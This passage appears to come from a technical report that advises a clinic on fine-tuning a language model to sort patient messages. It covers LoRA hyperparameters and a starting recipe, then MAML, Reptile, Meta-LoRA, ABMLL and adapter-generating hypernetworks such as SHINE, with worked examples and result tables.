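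When α is set to twice the rank, α divided by the rank is always 2, and higher ranks need smaller learning rates. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the best learning rate for a mathematics dataset fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives both patterns from theory. At rank 16, both conventions give an α of 32, so the clinic can use that value without choosing between them.

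**Learning rate.** LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and users who keep the old rate may wrongly conclude that LoRA works badly. Thinking Machines Lab estimated from 14 models that the rate should be 9.8 times higher, and perhaps 15 times higher for runs of under about 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with a best LoRA rate of 0.001 for models of all sizes. They consider the ratio uncertain because a wide range of rates worked almost equally well.

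Too high a rate can ruin the model, and the best rate also depends on the batch size, the number of examples in each step. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, show both effects in a small Gemma model trained on mathematics at rank 128. These are some of its test accuracies:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% | 15.9% |
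| 0.0011 | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| 0.0036 | 1.3% | 0.1% |

**Batch size.** In a test with 10,000 examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches. But the smallest batch isn't always best. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size and still saw accuracy vary by more than ten points. The best batch size depended mostly on dataset size, and larger datasets could use larger batches. Their smallest dataset had 25,000 examples, so the results support small batches for the clinic but don't give an exact size.

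**Number of passes.** O'Neill and colleagues found that, with 5,000 training examples, loss on held-out data was lowest after about two passes and then rose. Scores from the judge model held steady or improved through eight passes, but the models got worse at following general instructions. The researchers recommend about two passes and, where possible, adding examples rather than passes.

The clinic will probably need more than two passes. In batches of eight, two passes through 5,000 examples take 1,250 steps, but two passes through the clinic's 40 examples take only ten. More passes also raise the risk that the model memorises the messages.

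### Quantized training and other variants

Quantized training stores the frozen weights with fewer bits, typically four instead of 16, and trains the adapter at higher precision. An 8-billion-weight model then takes about 4 gigabytes instead of 16, which may let the clinic train on a computer it already owns. The evidence on quality is mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite one study in which quantized LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a test of general knowledge, and another in which it did worse across a wider set of tests. Quantized training makes sense for the clinic if the model wouldn't otherwise fit in memory.

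Researchers have also proposed many changes to LoRA itself. One is *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to imitate full fine-tuning more closely. Training software normally adjusts each step using running averages of past gradients. LoFT corrects these averages for the adapter's low-rank form, which also removes the need to choose α. Tastan and colleagues report consistently better results than with ordinary LoRA.

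Lee and colleagues suspected that such gains often come from poor tuning of ordinary LoRA. They reviewed 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. They then tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and nine variants, including LoFT. On mathematics with a small Qwen model, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another. Their tests don't rule out gains on other tasks, but the clinic should tune the learning rate of ordinary LoRA before it tries a variant.

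### A starting recipe for 50 examples

These settings are a reasonable starting point for a model with about eight billion weights. They are based on the findings above and some judgement, which is needed because researchers have rarely tuned LoRA on so little data.

| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | All attention and feed-forward matrices | Adapting attention alone works less well |
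| Rank | 16 | More than enough capacity, and a small file that is easy to serve |
| α | 32 | Matches both common conventions at this rank |
| Learning rate | Try 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 | Covers most of the best rates in recent studies of language models |
| Schedule | Lower the rate gradually to near zero | Steadier than a constant rate when the rate is high |
| Batch size | 8 | Gives five steps per pass through 40 examples |
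| Passes | Try 3, 5 and 10 | Allows 15 to 50 steps without showing each message dozens of times |
| Loss | Count only the label | The model doesn't need to learn to write patients' messages |

The clinic can choose among the nine combinations of learning rate and passes by cross-validation. Staff divide the 50 messages into five groups of ten, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. The dataset is small enough to test all nine combinations this way, which takes 45 short runs and about 2.2 million training tokens in total if each example has 200 tokens.

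Staff should compare the combinations by average loss on the held-out messages, because a single right or wrong answer changes accuracy by two percentage points. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss generally went with better answers when only the learning rate and batch size varied. Loss was a poor guide to the number of passes, so staff should also read the errors, especially any missed emergencies. If several combinations perform about equally well, the one with the lowest learning rate and fewest passes is the safest choice, since high rates and long training both increase forgetting.

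The clinic can then train the final adapter on all 50 messages. Since it used those messages to choose the settings, it needs newly labelled ones for the final test. It should test the best prompt on the same new messages and keep the adapter only if the adapter does clearly better than the prompt.

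## Training a model so that a few gradient steps suffice

LoRA starts from a general-purpose model that hasn't been adapted to sorting patient messages. If a developer has labelled messages from other clinics, they could first use MAML, Finn and colleagues' meta-learning algorithm, to find better starting weights. MAML works well on some groups of tasks, but ordinary training on the same data often works just as well, and researchers disagree about when MAML is worth the extra computation.

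### How MAML works

MAML consists of two loops. The inner loop adapts the model to one task, and the outer loop improves the starting weights θ, which all tasks share. Suppose the developer has data from 20 clinics, each with its own sorting rules. One round of training has five steps:

1. Pick a few clinics at random and split each one's messages into a support set and a query set.
2. For each clinic, start from θ and take a gradient step on the support set. The adapted weights are θ′ = θ − α∇S(θ), where S is the loss on the support set and α is the inner step size (not LoRA's scaling constant).
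3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the query set, Q(θ′).
4. Calculate how Q(θ′) would change if the starting weights θ were slightly different.
5. Add up these gradients over the clinics and move θ a short way in the direction that lowers the total. Then discard the adapted weights and start the next round.

MAML therefore minimises the sum of Q(θ − α∇S(θ)) over the tasks. Joint training, the ordinary alternative, trains one model on all the tasks at once and minimises the loss at θ itself. Weights from MAML may do badly on every task until the model adapts, because its objective includes only the loss after adaptation.

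Step 4 is the expensive one. A small change in θ moves the point from which the model adapts, but it also changes the gradient there, and so the size and direction of the inner step. Second derivatives measure how the gradient changes. By the chain rule:

∇Q(θ′) with respect to θ = (I − αH) × ∇Q(θ′) with respect to θ′

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ, and I is the identity matrix. Each additional inner step contributes another factor of this kind.

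For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. Software never builds it, because an extra backward pass gives the product of H and the gradient directly. But the software must keep the intermediate results of every inner step until that pass is over, so memory use grows with the number of steps. The original image experiments used networks of only four layers, and *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) lists difficulty scaling to deeper ones as a limitation of MAML. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reorganised the calculation and cut memory use more than tenfold compared with standard implementations.

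### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML leaves out the Hessian H. It adapts the model as before, computes the gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights, and applies that gradient to θ as if θ and the adapted weights were the same. Finn and colleagues found that this sped up computation by about 33% and barely changed accuracy on photographs. They suggest that their networks were almost linear over short distances, so H was close to zero.

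The first-order shortcut sometimes reduces accuracy more. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) report that full MAML reached 95.8% accuracy and first-order MAML 89.4% in a test with 20 handwritten characters and one example of each. They ran the first-order version with the settings chosen for full MAML, so separate tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The same paper introduces Reptile, which is simpler still because it needs neither second derivatives nor a query set. It takes several gradient steps on one task, moves θ part of the way towards the resulting parameters, and repeats this with another task. On a photograph test, Reptile reached 50.0% accuracy and MAML reached 48.7%. On the test with 20 characters, Reptile reached 89.4%.

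To explain why Reptile works without held-out examples, Nichol and colleagues approximated the updates of all three algorithms for small steps and found the same two terms in each. The first term lowers the average loss, as joint training does. The second moves θ toward values where gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step on one batch also helps with the next. With two batches, the weight of this alignment term relative to the first is 2α in MAML, α in first-order MAML and α/2 in Reptile. Ordinary training on small batches also produces some alignment, so Nichol and colleagues predicted that joint training followed by fine-tuning would remain a strong competitor to meta-learning.

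### A worked example with two tasks

A model with a single weight θ can show how the methods differ. Suppose each task has the loss ½a(θ − c)², where c is the best weight for the task and a sets how steep the loss is. Task A has a = 1 and c = 0, and task B has a = 4 and c = 10. Within each task, the support and query losses are the same. The inner step size is 0.2.

The gradient is a(θ − c), so one step multiplies the distance to the best weight by 1 − 0.2a. That factor is 0.8 for task A and 0.2 for task B. After one step, the loss is 0.32θ² on task A and 0.08(θ − 10)² on task B. Each method settles where its gradients for the two tasks cancel:

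- Joint training uses the gradients before adaptation: θ + 4(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 8.
- MAML uses the gradients of the losses after adaptation: 0.64θ + 0.16(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 2.
- First-order MAML uses the gradients at the adapted weights: 0.8θ + 0.8(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 5.

| Method | Start | Total loss before the step | Task A after | Task B after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 8 | 40 | 20.48 | 0.32 | 20.8 |
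| First-order MAML | 5 | 62.5 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| MAML | 2 | 130 | 1.28 | 5.12 | 6.4 |

Joint training starts near task B's best weight because B's loss rises steeply with distance from it. This steepness also makes the gradient large, so a single step removes four-fifths of the distance to B's best weight, but only a fifth of the distance on task A. MAML therefore starts close to A's best weight and relies on adaptation to reduce the loss on B. Its start is by far the worst of the three before adaptation and the best afterwards.

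First-order MAML stops at 5 because the gradients at the adapted weights, 4 and −4, cancel. Full MAML multiplies them by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 3.2 and −0.8, so it keeps moving towards A.

Reptile with one inner step is the same as joint training and settles at 8. With five inner steps it settles at about 6, and as the number of steps grows, it approaches 5, halfway between the two best weights.

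MAML's benefit also depends on the size of the inner step. With a step of 0.01 instead of 0.2, adaptation would hardly change the model, and MAML would settle at 7.9, almost the same point as joint training.

*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) proves a general version of this result for linear models. It defines a task as hard if gradient descent solves it slowly. MAML beats joint training by a wide margin only if some tasks are much harder than others, the hard tasks have similar solutions, and those solutions are far from the centre of the easy tasks' solutions. If all tasks are equally hard, both methods choose the same starting point. If the hard tasks' solutions are scattered, no starting point is close to all of them.

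Under these conditions, joint training leaves about 1 + R²/r times as much error after adaptation as MAML does, where R is the distance between the centres of the hard and easy solutions and r is the variance of the hard ones. The result also requires many more adaptation examples than the model has dimensions, since a gradient from a few examples is noisy. This condition is hard to meet in few-shot learning, although Collins and colleagues point out that real data often vary in far fewer dimensions than the model has.

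They also tested the idea on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each task was to tell five characters apart from one example of each. Easy tasks mixed alphabets, while hard tasks took all five characters from a single alphabet. MAML's accuracy on hard tasks from new alphabets was 81.2% when the hard tasks came from ten alphabets in all, and 95.4% when they came from only two, one for training and one for testing. As the theory predicts, MAML did better when the hard tasks were more alike.

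### The original experiments

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on images, curves and simulated robots. In the main image test, the model had to tell apart five classes it had never seen, drawn from MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With one example per class, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison and 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With five examples per class, MAML reached 63.1%, the best earlier method 60.6% and fine-tuning 49.8%.

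In the curve test, each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the model had to reconstruct the wave from a few points. With five points, a model pretrained on all the waves had a mean squared error of 2.41 after one gradient step and 2.19 after ten. For MAML, the errors were 0.67 and 0.35. Pretraining fails here because the correct output for a given input differs from wave to wave, so joint training can learn only the average output. In Nichol and colleagues' version of the test, that average is zero for every input.

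In one control test, a simulated running robot had to learn from rewards whether to go forwards or backwards. Its average score rose from −51 to 293 after one gradient step based on 20 trial runs. Ordinary pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

MAML works with any model trained by gradient descent, so researchers have since used its two loops to train low-rank adapters and reward models, and to protect safety behaviour.

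### Fast learning or good features?

MAML might teach a model to learn quickly, as the name "meta-learning" suggests, or it might give the model good features, meaning internal signals that are useful for many tasks, so that there is little left to learn. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tests which explanation is right. It separates the last layer of the network, which turns features into class labels, from the earlier layers, which compute the features. The last layer always has to change, because its first output might mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

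Raghu et al. trained a network with MAML on MiniImageNet, then froze the earlier layers while the network adapted to new tasks. Accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Even when all the layers could adapt, the earlier ones hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between their outputs before and after adaptation was above 0.9, compared with below 0.5 for the last layer.

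Raghu and colleagues then built a simpler algorithm, ANIL (almost no inner loop), which adapts only the last layer during both training and testing. They also tried removing the last layer after training and labelling each new image by its similarity to the labelled examples. These are the accuracies:

| Test | MAML | ANIL | No last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example each | 46.9% | 46.7% | 48.0% |
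| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples each | 63.1% | 61.5% | 62.2% |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, 1 example each | 93.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

ANIL also made each training round 1.7 times faster and each adaptation to a new task 4.1 times faster. MAML's success on these benchmarks therefore comes almost entirely from features the model already has before it sees the new task.

### Is ordinary pretraining enough?

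If good features are what matters, a developer might get them without meta-learning. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) merged all the training tasks into one large classification task and trained a network on it in the ordinary way. For each new task, they kept the network fixed and fitted only a linear classifier to its features.

On MiniImageNet, this simple method reached 62.0% accuracy with one example per class and 79.6% with five. The best earlier meta-learner with the same type of network reached 62.6% and 78.6%. On a larger set of photographs, the simple method was about three points ahead. It averaged 68.0% on Meta-Dataset, which combines ten image collections, compared with 60.9% for the best of seven earlier methods chosen for each collection.

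Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite, with one-example accuracy of 48.4% for features from MAML and 39.7% for features from ordinary classification. The discrepancy is probably due in part to how the two teams measured features. Raghu and colleagues compared images by similarity, while Tian and colleagues trained a classifier, which raised their own five-example accuracy from 70.0% to 78.3%. Tian and colleagues also used wider networks and varied the training images by cropping and recolouring them.

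How a developer combines the tasks matters even more. Raghu and colleagues also trained a network on all the tasks at once with a shared last layer, so the same output had to represent "dog" in one task and "airplane" in another. The resulting features gave 26.5% accuracy, worse than the 32.9% from a network with random weights. Collins and colleagues used the same kind of joint training as their comparison, so part of MAML's large lead in their image tests may come from a weak baseline. Tian and colleagues avoided the conflict by giving every class its own output.

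They acknowledge that this is possible only because the classes in these benchmarks don't overlap, and that MAML may still be better for problems such as control. The clinics' tasks do overlap, since one clinic may label a message about a mild rash "self-care" while another labels it "routine appointment". Merging their data would therefore produce contradictions, as with the sine waves. With a language model, the developer could remove many of these contradictions by putting each clinic's written rules in the prompt.

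Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, argued that earlier comparisons of pre-training and meta-learning were unfair because they used different networks for each. They trained both with the same network and optimiser on 21 image benchmarks until neither improved further. They also measured how diverse the tasks in each benchmark were by using a fixed network to summarise each task as a vector, then taking the average distance between the vectors.

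The table shows how often each method was better. The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation across tasks. Statisticians usually call an effect size of 0.2 small. The averages exclude comparisons with no clear difference.

| Diversity of tasks | Pretraining better | MAML better | No clear difference | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 for pretraining |
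| High | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.11 for MAML |

Miranda and colleagues conclude that diversity decides which method is better, though only by a small margin. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because their table includes most models twice, once after five adaptation steps and once after ten. MAML also won on the three least diverse benchmarks, which doesn't fit their explanation. The average differences are small, but individual differences are large in both directions, from 1.33 in favour of pretraining, on photographs of textures, to 1.04 in favour of MAML, on photographs of birds. The results refute the claim that pretraining always wins, but a developer can't predict the better method from diversity alone and would have to try both.

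MAML still does better on some practical problems. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) describes models that predict how neurons respond to stimulation and that need calibration for each new recording session. With 1,000 calibration samples, MAML explained 39.7% of the variation in the responses, compared with 34.5% for simpler pretraining. The results for language models are less encouraging. In *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025), MAML sped up pretraining, but three of the four models became worse at predicting general text.

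### When new tasks differ from the training tasks

All these methods assume that new tasks resemble the training tasks. When they don't, MAML can do worse than joint training. In the two-task example, suppose a new task is as shallow as task A, but its best weight is 20. After one step, the loss is 104 from MAML's start at 2 and 46 from the joint start at 8. MAML's start is closer to A because A learns slowly, but the new task, which is equally slow, lies in the other direction.

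Standard benchmarks rarely test this. They take the test classes from the same collection as the training classes, so a model trained on handwritten characters is tested on other handwritten characters. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured how much sharing a collection helps. They tested three meta-learning methods that classify images by comparing them with labelled examples, using eight image collections that included photographs, medical scans, musical notation and several scripts. They did not test MAML.

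Training on other classes from the same collection raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 percentage points over no prior training, while training on a different collection raised it by 23.8 points. These gains differed by only two to three points for the two collections of everyday photographs, but by much more for specialised images such as historical scripts.

Scores depended heavily on the training data. On one Omniglot test, models trained on other collections scored between 45.5% and 72.6%, depending on the collection. Models trained on Omniglot itself scored 61.7%, lower than those trained on the best outside collection. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also developed a way to rank possible sources before training by comparing properties of the images. The source chosen this way was typically within 1.4 points of the best one.

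*Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* cites similar evidence for MAML, which does worse when training and test tasks come from different datasets. Reusing features may partly explain this. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a variant of MAML that freezes the last layer during adaptation, so the earlier layers must change. BOIL did better than MAML and ANIL on tasks from a new domain. Raghu and colleagues' finding may therefore apply mainly to benchmarks where the old features still fit the new tasks.

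Training tasks can also differ too much from one another. In *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning*, Baik, Hong and Lee (2019) measured the angle between the direction each task would move the starting weights and the direction MAML moves them. The angle was largest in the deeper layers, which compute the most task-specific features. They then shrank the starting weights before adaptation, by an amount that depends on the layer and the task. This improved accuracy, which suggests that shared starting weights can contain information that reduces accuracy on some tasks.

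A developer who prepares a model for new clinics should therefore hold out whole clinics for testing, as well as individual messages. At least one held-out clinic should differ from the rest, such as a children's clinic if the others treat adults. The developer should also train a second model jointly on the same data, then adapt both models to each held-out clinic with the same 40 messages. If the MAML model isn't clearly better on those clinics, the developer should use joint training, which takes less compute.

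## Combining meta-learning with low-rank adapters

A developer with labelled messages from many clinics would normally train one model on all of them, then let each new clinic add its own LoRA adapter. The joint training doesn't account for the later adapter, so it can produce a model that a small adapter can't fully correct. Including adapters in the training has raised accuracy by a few percentage points in most tests. Researchers have also trained networks that read a text and output an adapter in under a second, but the adapted model usually answers less accurately than a model with the same text in its prompt.

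### Why joint training can leave a model hard to adapt

*Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (Block, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem in a linear model, where a single matrix turns inputs into outputs. The correct matrix for task t is M + uₜuₜᵀ, where all tasks share the matrix M and the column vector uₜ is specific to task t. Joint training minimises the total error over the training tasks, so it learns M plus the average of uₜuₜᵀ over those tasks.

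Suppose there are three training tasks and one new task, and their four columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. With a suitable choice of coordinates, each task then adds 1 to a different place on the diagonal of M:

| Matrix | Added to the diagonal of M |
|---|---|
| Training task 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Training task 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Training task 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Result of joint training | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
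| New task | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

After joint training, an adapter for the new task has to add −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and 1, which is a rank-4 change. The best rank-1 adapter adds the 1 and leaves three errors of 1/3. The loss in this model is half the sum of the squared errors, so the remaining loss is ½ × 3 × (1/3)² = 1/6. If the developer had started from M, a rank-1 adapter would have reduced the loss to 0.

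Joint training succeeds at its own objective, with a total loss of 1 on the three training tasks before any adaptation, compared with 1.5 for M. It does this by mixing all three tasks into the shared weights, and the new clinic's adapter then has to remove those tasks.

Block and colleagues' conclusion that more training tasks make matters worse holds for the rank needed for a perfect fit, which is T + 1 after joint training on T tasks of this kind. But the loss that a rank-1 adapter leaves in this example is 1/(2T), which falls as tasks are added and would be only 0.005 with 100 training tasks.

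### Meta-LoRA

To find weights that adapt well, Block and colleagues give every training task its own adapter and train the adapters together with the shared weights. Their objective, Meta-LoRA, is:

minimise over W the sum over tasks of [ the minimum over Bₜ and Aₜ of Lₜ(W + BₜAₜ) ]

Here Lₜ is the loss on task t, and Bₜ and Aₜ are that task's thin matrices. After training, the developer keeps W, discards these adapters, and fits a new adapter to each new task. MAML also trains shared weights to minimize the loss after adaptation, but it computes that loss after a fixed number of gradient steps, while Meta-LoRA's objective uses the best possible adapter for each task. Ordinary gradient descent can update W and the adapters together, so Meta-LoRA needs no second derivatives.

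In the linear model, Block and colleagues prove how large an adapter the new task will need. If each task-specific part has rank k, a model trained jointly on T tasks needs an adapter of rank k(T + 1) to fit the new task perfectly. With Meta-LoRA and at least three training tasks, M is the only shared matrix that fits the training data perfectly, so an adapter of rank k is enough. With two tasks, infinitely many combinations of shared matrix and adapters can fit the training data perfectly, but the shared matrix is always close enough to M that an adapter of rank 3k is sufficient.

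Block and colleagues prove that, for two tasks, a suitable gradient method can converge only to a perfect solution. For three or more, they construct tasks on which the method can get stuck at a worse point, though this almost never happened in simulations with random tasks.

The assumptions exclude much of what makes few-shot adaptation difficult. The theorems assume unlimited data, even for the new task, so they don't cover the noise in 40 labelled messages. They also require that no task part can be built from the others, whereas clinics' rules probably overlap a good deal. The linear model can't tell which task an input belongs to, so joint training can only learn an average across tasks. A language model can read each clinic's rules in the prompt, so it may not need to average them.

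Block and colleagues also tested Meta-LoRA on ConvAI2, a collection of conversations between speakers with assigned personas. RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, had to pick the real next line from 20 candidates, so guessing would score 5%. The researchers trained the shared weights on ten personas, with about 117 examples each, and then fitted adapters for ten new personas. These are the average accuracies:

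| Training before adaptation | New rank-8 adapter | New rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 41.5% | 39.6% |
| Meta-LoRA with rank-8 adapters | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| Meta-LoRA with rank-16 adapters | Not reported | 40.2% |

With rank-8 adapters throughout, Meta-LoRA did better on all ten personas. But training it with rank-16 adapters removed nearly all the advantage, and the theory doesn't explain why. The researchers also picked the best training epoch using the same held-out examples they used to report accuracy, which probably inflates every score in the table. The experiment supports the idea but is too small to show how much a developer with a modern model would gain.

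### Meta-learning with eight billion weights

The memory that meta-learning needs becomes a serious obstacle with larger models. MAML-en-LLM, a 2024 version of MAML for language models, uses second derivatives and saves a separate model for each task. Zhang and colleagues at Princeton, who prepared adapters on 34 tasks, thought this took too much memory and designed a method that needs less, ABMLL (amortized Bayesian meta-learning for LoRA).

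ABMLL describes each adapted weight by a mean and a variance instead of a single number. It uses four LoRA pairs, which hold the means and variances of the shared weights and those of the current task's weights. Training on each task has three steps:

1. Take five gradient steps on the task's own pairs.
2. Take one step on the shared pairs.
3. Copy the shared pairs over the task's pairs and move on to the next task.

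Because all tasks reuse the same four pairs, memory doesn't grow with the number of tasks. On the classification tasks, peak memory was only 7.6% higher than for plain LoRA.

The training loss includes a penalty for moving the task's weights away from the shared ones. Because the penalty covers billions of weights, it would outweigh the error on the data at full strength, so Zhang and colleagues multiply it by a constant β. Validation accuracy was 64.5% with β = 1, 75.2% with β = 10⁻⁸, and 60.6% with β = 10⁻¹⁶, where the penalty has almost no effect.

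For each new task, the model took five gradient steps with two examples each, for a total of ten examples. The table compares ABMLL with Reptile and two ways of training plain LoRA. In the inference test, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, new classification tasks | Llama 3 8B, inference | Qwen2 7B, new classification tasks | Qwen2 7B, multiple-choice questions |
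|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, all tasks shuffled | 71.6% | 78.5% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| Plain LoRA, one task at a time | 74.5% | 75.5% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
| Reptile | 73.0% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| ABMLL | 75.2% | 82.2% | 74.1% | 77.2% |

ABMLL was best on new classification tasks with both models. Reptile did better on inference with Llama and on multiple-choice questions with Qwen, where ABMLL scored slightly below plain LoRA. With Llama, ABMLL and Reptile tied on multiple-choice questions and on recognising paraphrases.

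The baseline in the second row, plain LoRA trained on one task at a time, is close to a form of meta-learning itself. Reptile moved the shared weights halfway towards each task's weights in this experiment, and this baseline in effect moves them all the way. On Llama's classification tasks, it achieved 2.9 of ABMLL's 3.6-point gain, though it used a lower learning rate than shuffled training, which may explain some of the difference. On inference tasks, it did worse than shuffled training, while both meta-learning methods did clearly better.

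ABMLL also had the lowest calibration error (ECE) on Llama's classification tasks, at 0.262, compared with 0.278 for Reptile and 0.318 for shuffled LoRA. This is still poor, because a model with ABMLL's accuracy that gave every answer a probability of 100% would have an ECE of 0.248, equal to its error rate. The improvement over plain LoRA may therefore come mostly from getting more answers right.

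Examples in the prompt increased ABMLL's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested Llama with examples in every prompt, accuracy on the new classification tasks was 71.0% with ordinary training, 74.2% with Reptile and 77.4% with ABMLL. On legal questions, which were unlike the training tasks, the three methods scored 77.1%, 79.1% and 79.5%. On chemistry questions, they scored within a point of one another with Llama, but meta-learning added about five points with Qwen.

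Vetcha, Xu and Liu argue in *Decoupling Generalization and Adaptation in Meta-Learning for Large Language Models* that learning a generally useful starting point should be separated from learning an efficient way to adapt. They argue that MAML-en-LLM and ABMLL try to learn both at the same time, and that this limits both.

### One gradient step in place of a prompt

Meta-learning can also prepare a model to take in a single piece of text, such as a new triage guideline. Zhang and colleagues at MIT tried this with Llama 3.2 1B on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They wanted to narrow the gap they had found between a prompt (87.7% accuracy) and one ordinary gradient step (47.3%).

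Their method uses MAML's two loops. In the inner loop, the model takes one gradient step on a passage, learning to predict its next tokens. In the outer loop, they adjust the starting weights so that the updated model, without the passage in its prompt, gives the same probabilities as the original model with it. The prompted model supplies the training targets, so nobody has to write correct answers. A second version, which used known correct answers as targets, gave very similar results.

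Most of the detailed results come from the version with correct answers. Meta-training all the weights gave 58.6% accuracy after one step. Meta-training a LoRA adapter and taking the step on that adapter alone gave 72.0%, compared with 45.1% for an untrained adapter. The meta-trained adapter closed about 60% of the gap between an ordinary step and a prompt.

The researchers suggest that the small adapter did better than the full model because SQuAD had too little data to meta-train all the weights without overfitting. LoRA's starting values may also matter. In an ordinary adapter, B starts at zero, so the first step can use only the random input directions in A, but meta-training can choose better directions.

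The model used the passage, since a gradient step on an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy and the meta-trained model rarely knew the answer before the step. But the method had two serious weaknesses. Meta-training on Wikipedia text barely helped with SQuAD, where accuracy after a step was 47.8%. The model also retained multiple passages poorly. The fully meta-trained model scored 57.2% after learning one passage but 39.6% after learning 16 together, below the untrained model's 42.6%. Even a model trained with 16 passages at a time scored only 46.6%.

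A clinic with a dozen guidelines would do better to put the relevant one in the prompt. Meta-training also needed a lot of memory for such a small model, and a batch of 16 examples nearly filled an 80-gigabyte chip.

### Networks that output an adapter

A hypernetwork takes in text and outputs the weights of an adapter in a single pass. The developer first trains the hypernetwork on many texts, as in meta-learning. It can then produce an adapter for a new text without any gradient steps.

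Text-to-LoRA (2025) generates an adapter from a short description of a task, such as "sort patient messages by urgency". According to *LatentSkill* (2026), one small network receives a representation of the task and a label for each layer and type of matrix, and outputs the adapter piece by piece. Doc-to-LoRA (2026) generates an adapter from a document. According to *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), it compresses a language model's internal states for the document and decodes them into an adapter. It is trained to approximate the behaviour of a model that has the document in its prompt. It processes the sections of a long document separately and joins the resulting adapters, which raises the rank.

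Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, argue that generating an adapter in separate pieces misses how the layers depend on one another. Their hypernetwork works in four steps:

1. It adds 148 learned "memory tokens" to the end of the document and runs everything through the language model, Qwen3-8B, with a helper adapter attached.
2. It collects the model's internal states for the memory tokens from every layer. These contain as many numbers as the new adapter has weights.
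3. A small transformer network mixes the states across tokens and layers, and reshapes the result into a rank-8 adapter.
4. The language model loads this adapter and answers questions without the document.

SHINE keeps the language model frozen during training. The first stage uses six billion tokens of text, and the model must reproduce each document using only the adapter generated from it. Sometimes the hypernetwork receives only the first 70% to 90% of the document. The second stage uses questions and answers about documents.

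The researchers tested it on conversations about short web passages. The F1 score here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | F1 score | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 23.2 | None |
| LoRA trained on questions about the document | 33.0 | 29.3 seconds |
| SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 seconds |
| Document in the prompt | 69.4 | None |

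SHINE recovered 70% of the benefit of having the document in the prompt and was about a hundred times faster than training an adapter. The trained adapters may be a weak comparison, since each learned from only five conversations. On SQuAD, SHINE scored 63.6, while a model trained on 200 passages and additional text written by GPT-4.1 reportedly scored 59.4. That lead is small given that SHINE had a new adapter for each passage.

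SHINE scored higher than the prompted model on three of six question-answering benchmarks. An adapter made from a document is unlikely to hold more information than the document itself, so extra information probably doesn't explain the higher scores. SHINE had been trained on data of this kind and the prompted model had not, so SHINE had probably learned how long the expected answers were and how to phrase them.

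SHINE did much worse on longer texts. Adding distracting passages to SQuAD texts lowered its score from 63.6 to 44.5 at about 1,000 tokens and 37.5 at 2,000, while the prompted model stayed at about 85. A version that processes long documents in chunks also scored below prompting on all six tasks in a long-document benchmark. It was far behind on five and close on the sixth, which was summarising meetings in response to a query.

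### Adapters made from instructions and feedback

*LatentSkill* applies SHINE's design to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Agents often have a written procedure, or skill, in the prompt at every step, so moving it into an adapter saves a lot of repeated text. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on 171,000 skill documents and then on 737 successful task records from OpenAI's o3. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. All the trained methods in this table learned from the same task records:

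| Method, using Qwen3-8B | Success on ALFWorld's unseen split |
|---|---|
| Skill in the prompt, no training | 56.0% |
| Skill in the prompt, full fine-tuning | 51.5% |
| One trained LoRA adapter per skill | 50.0% |
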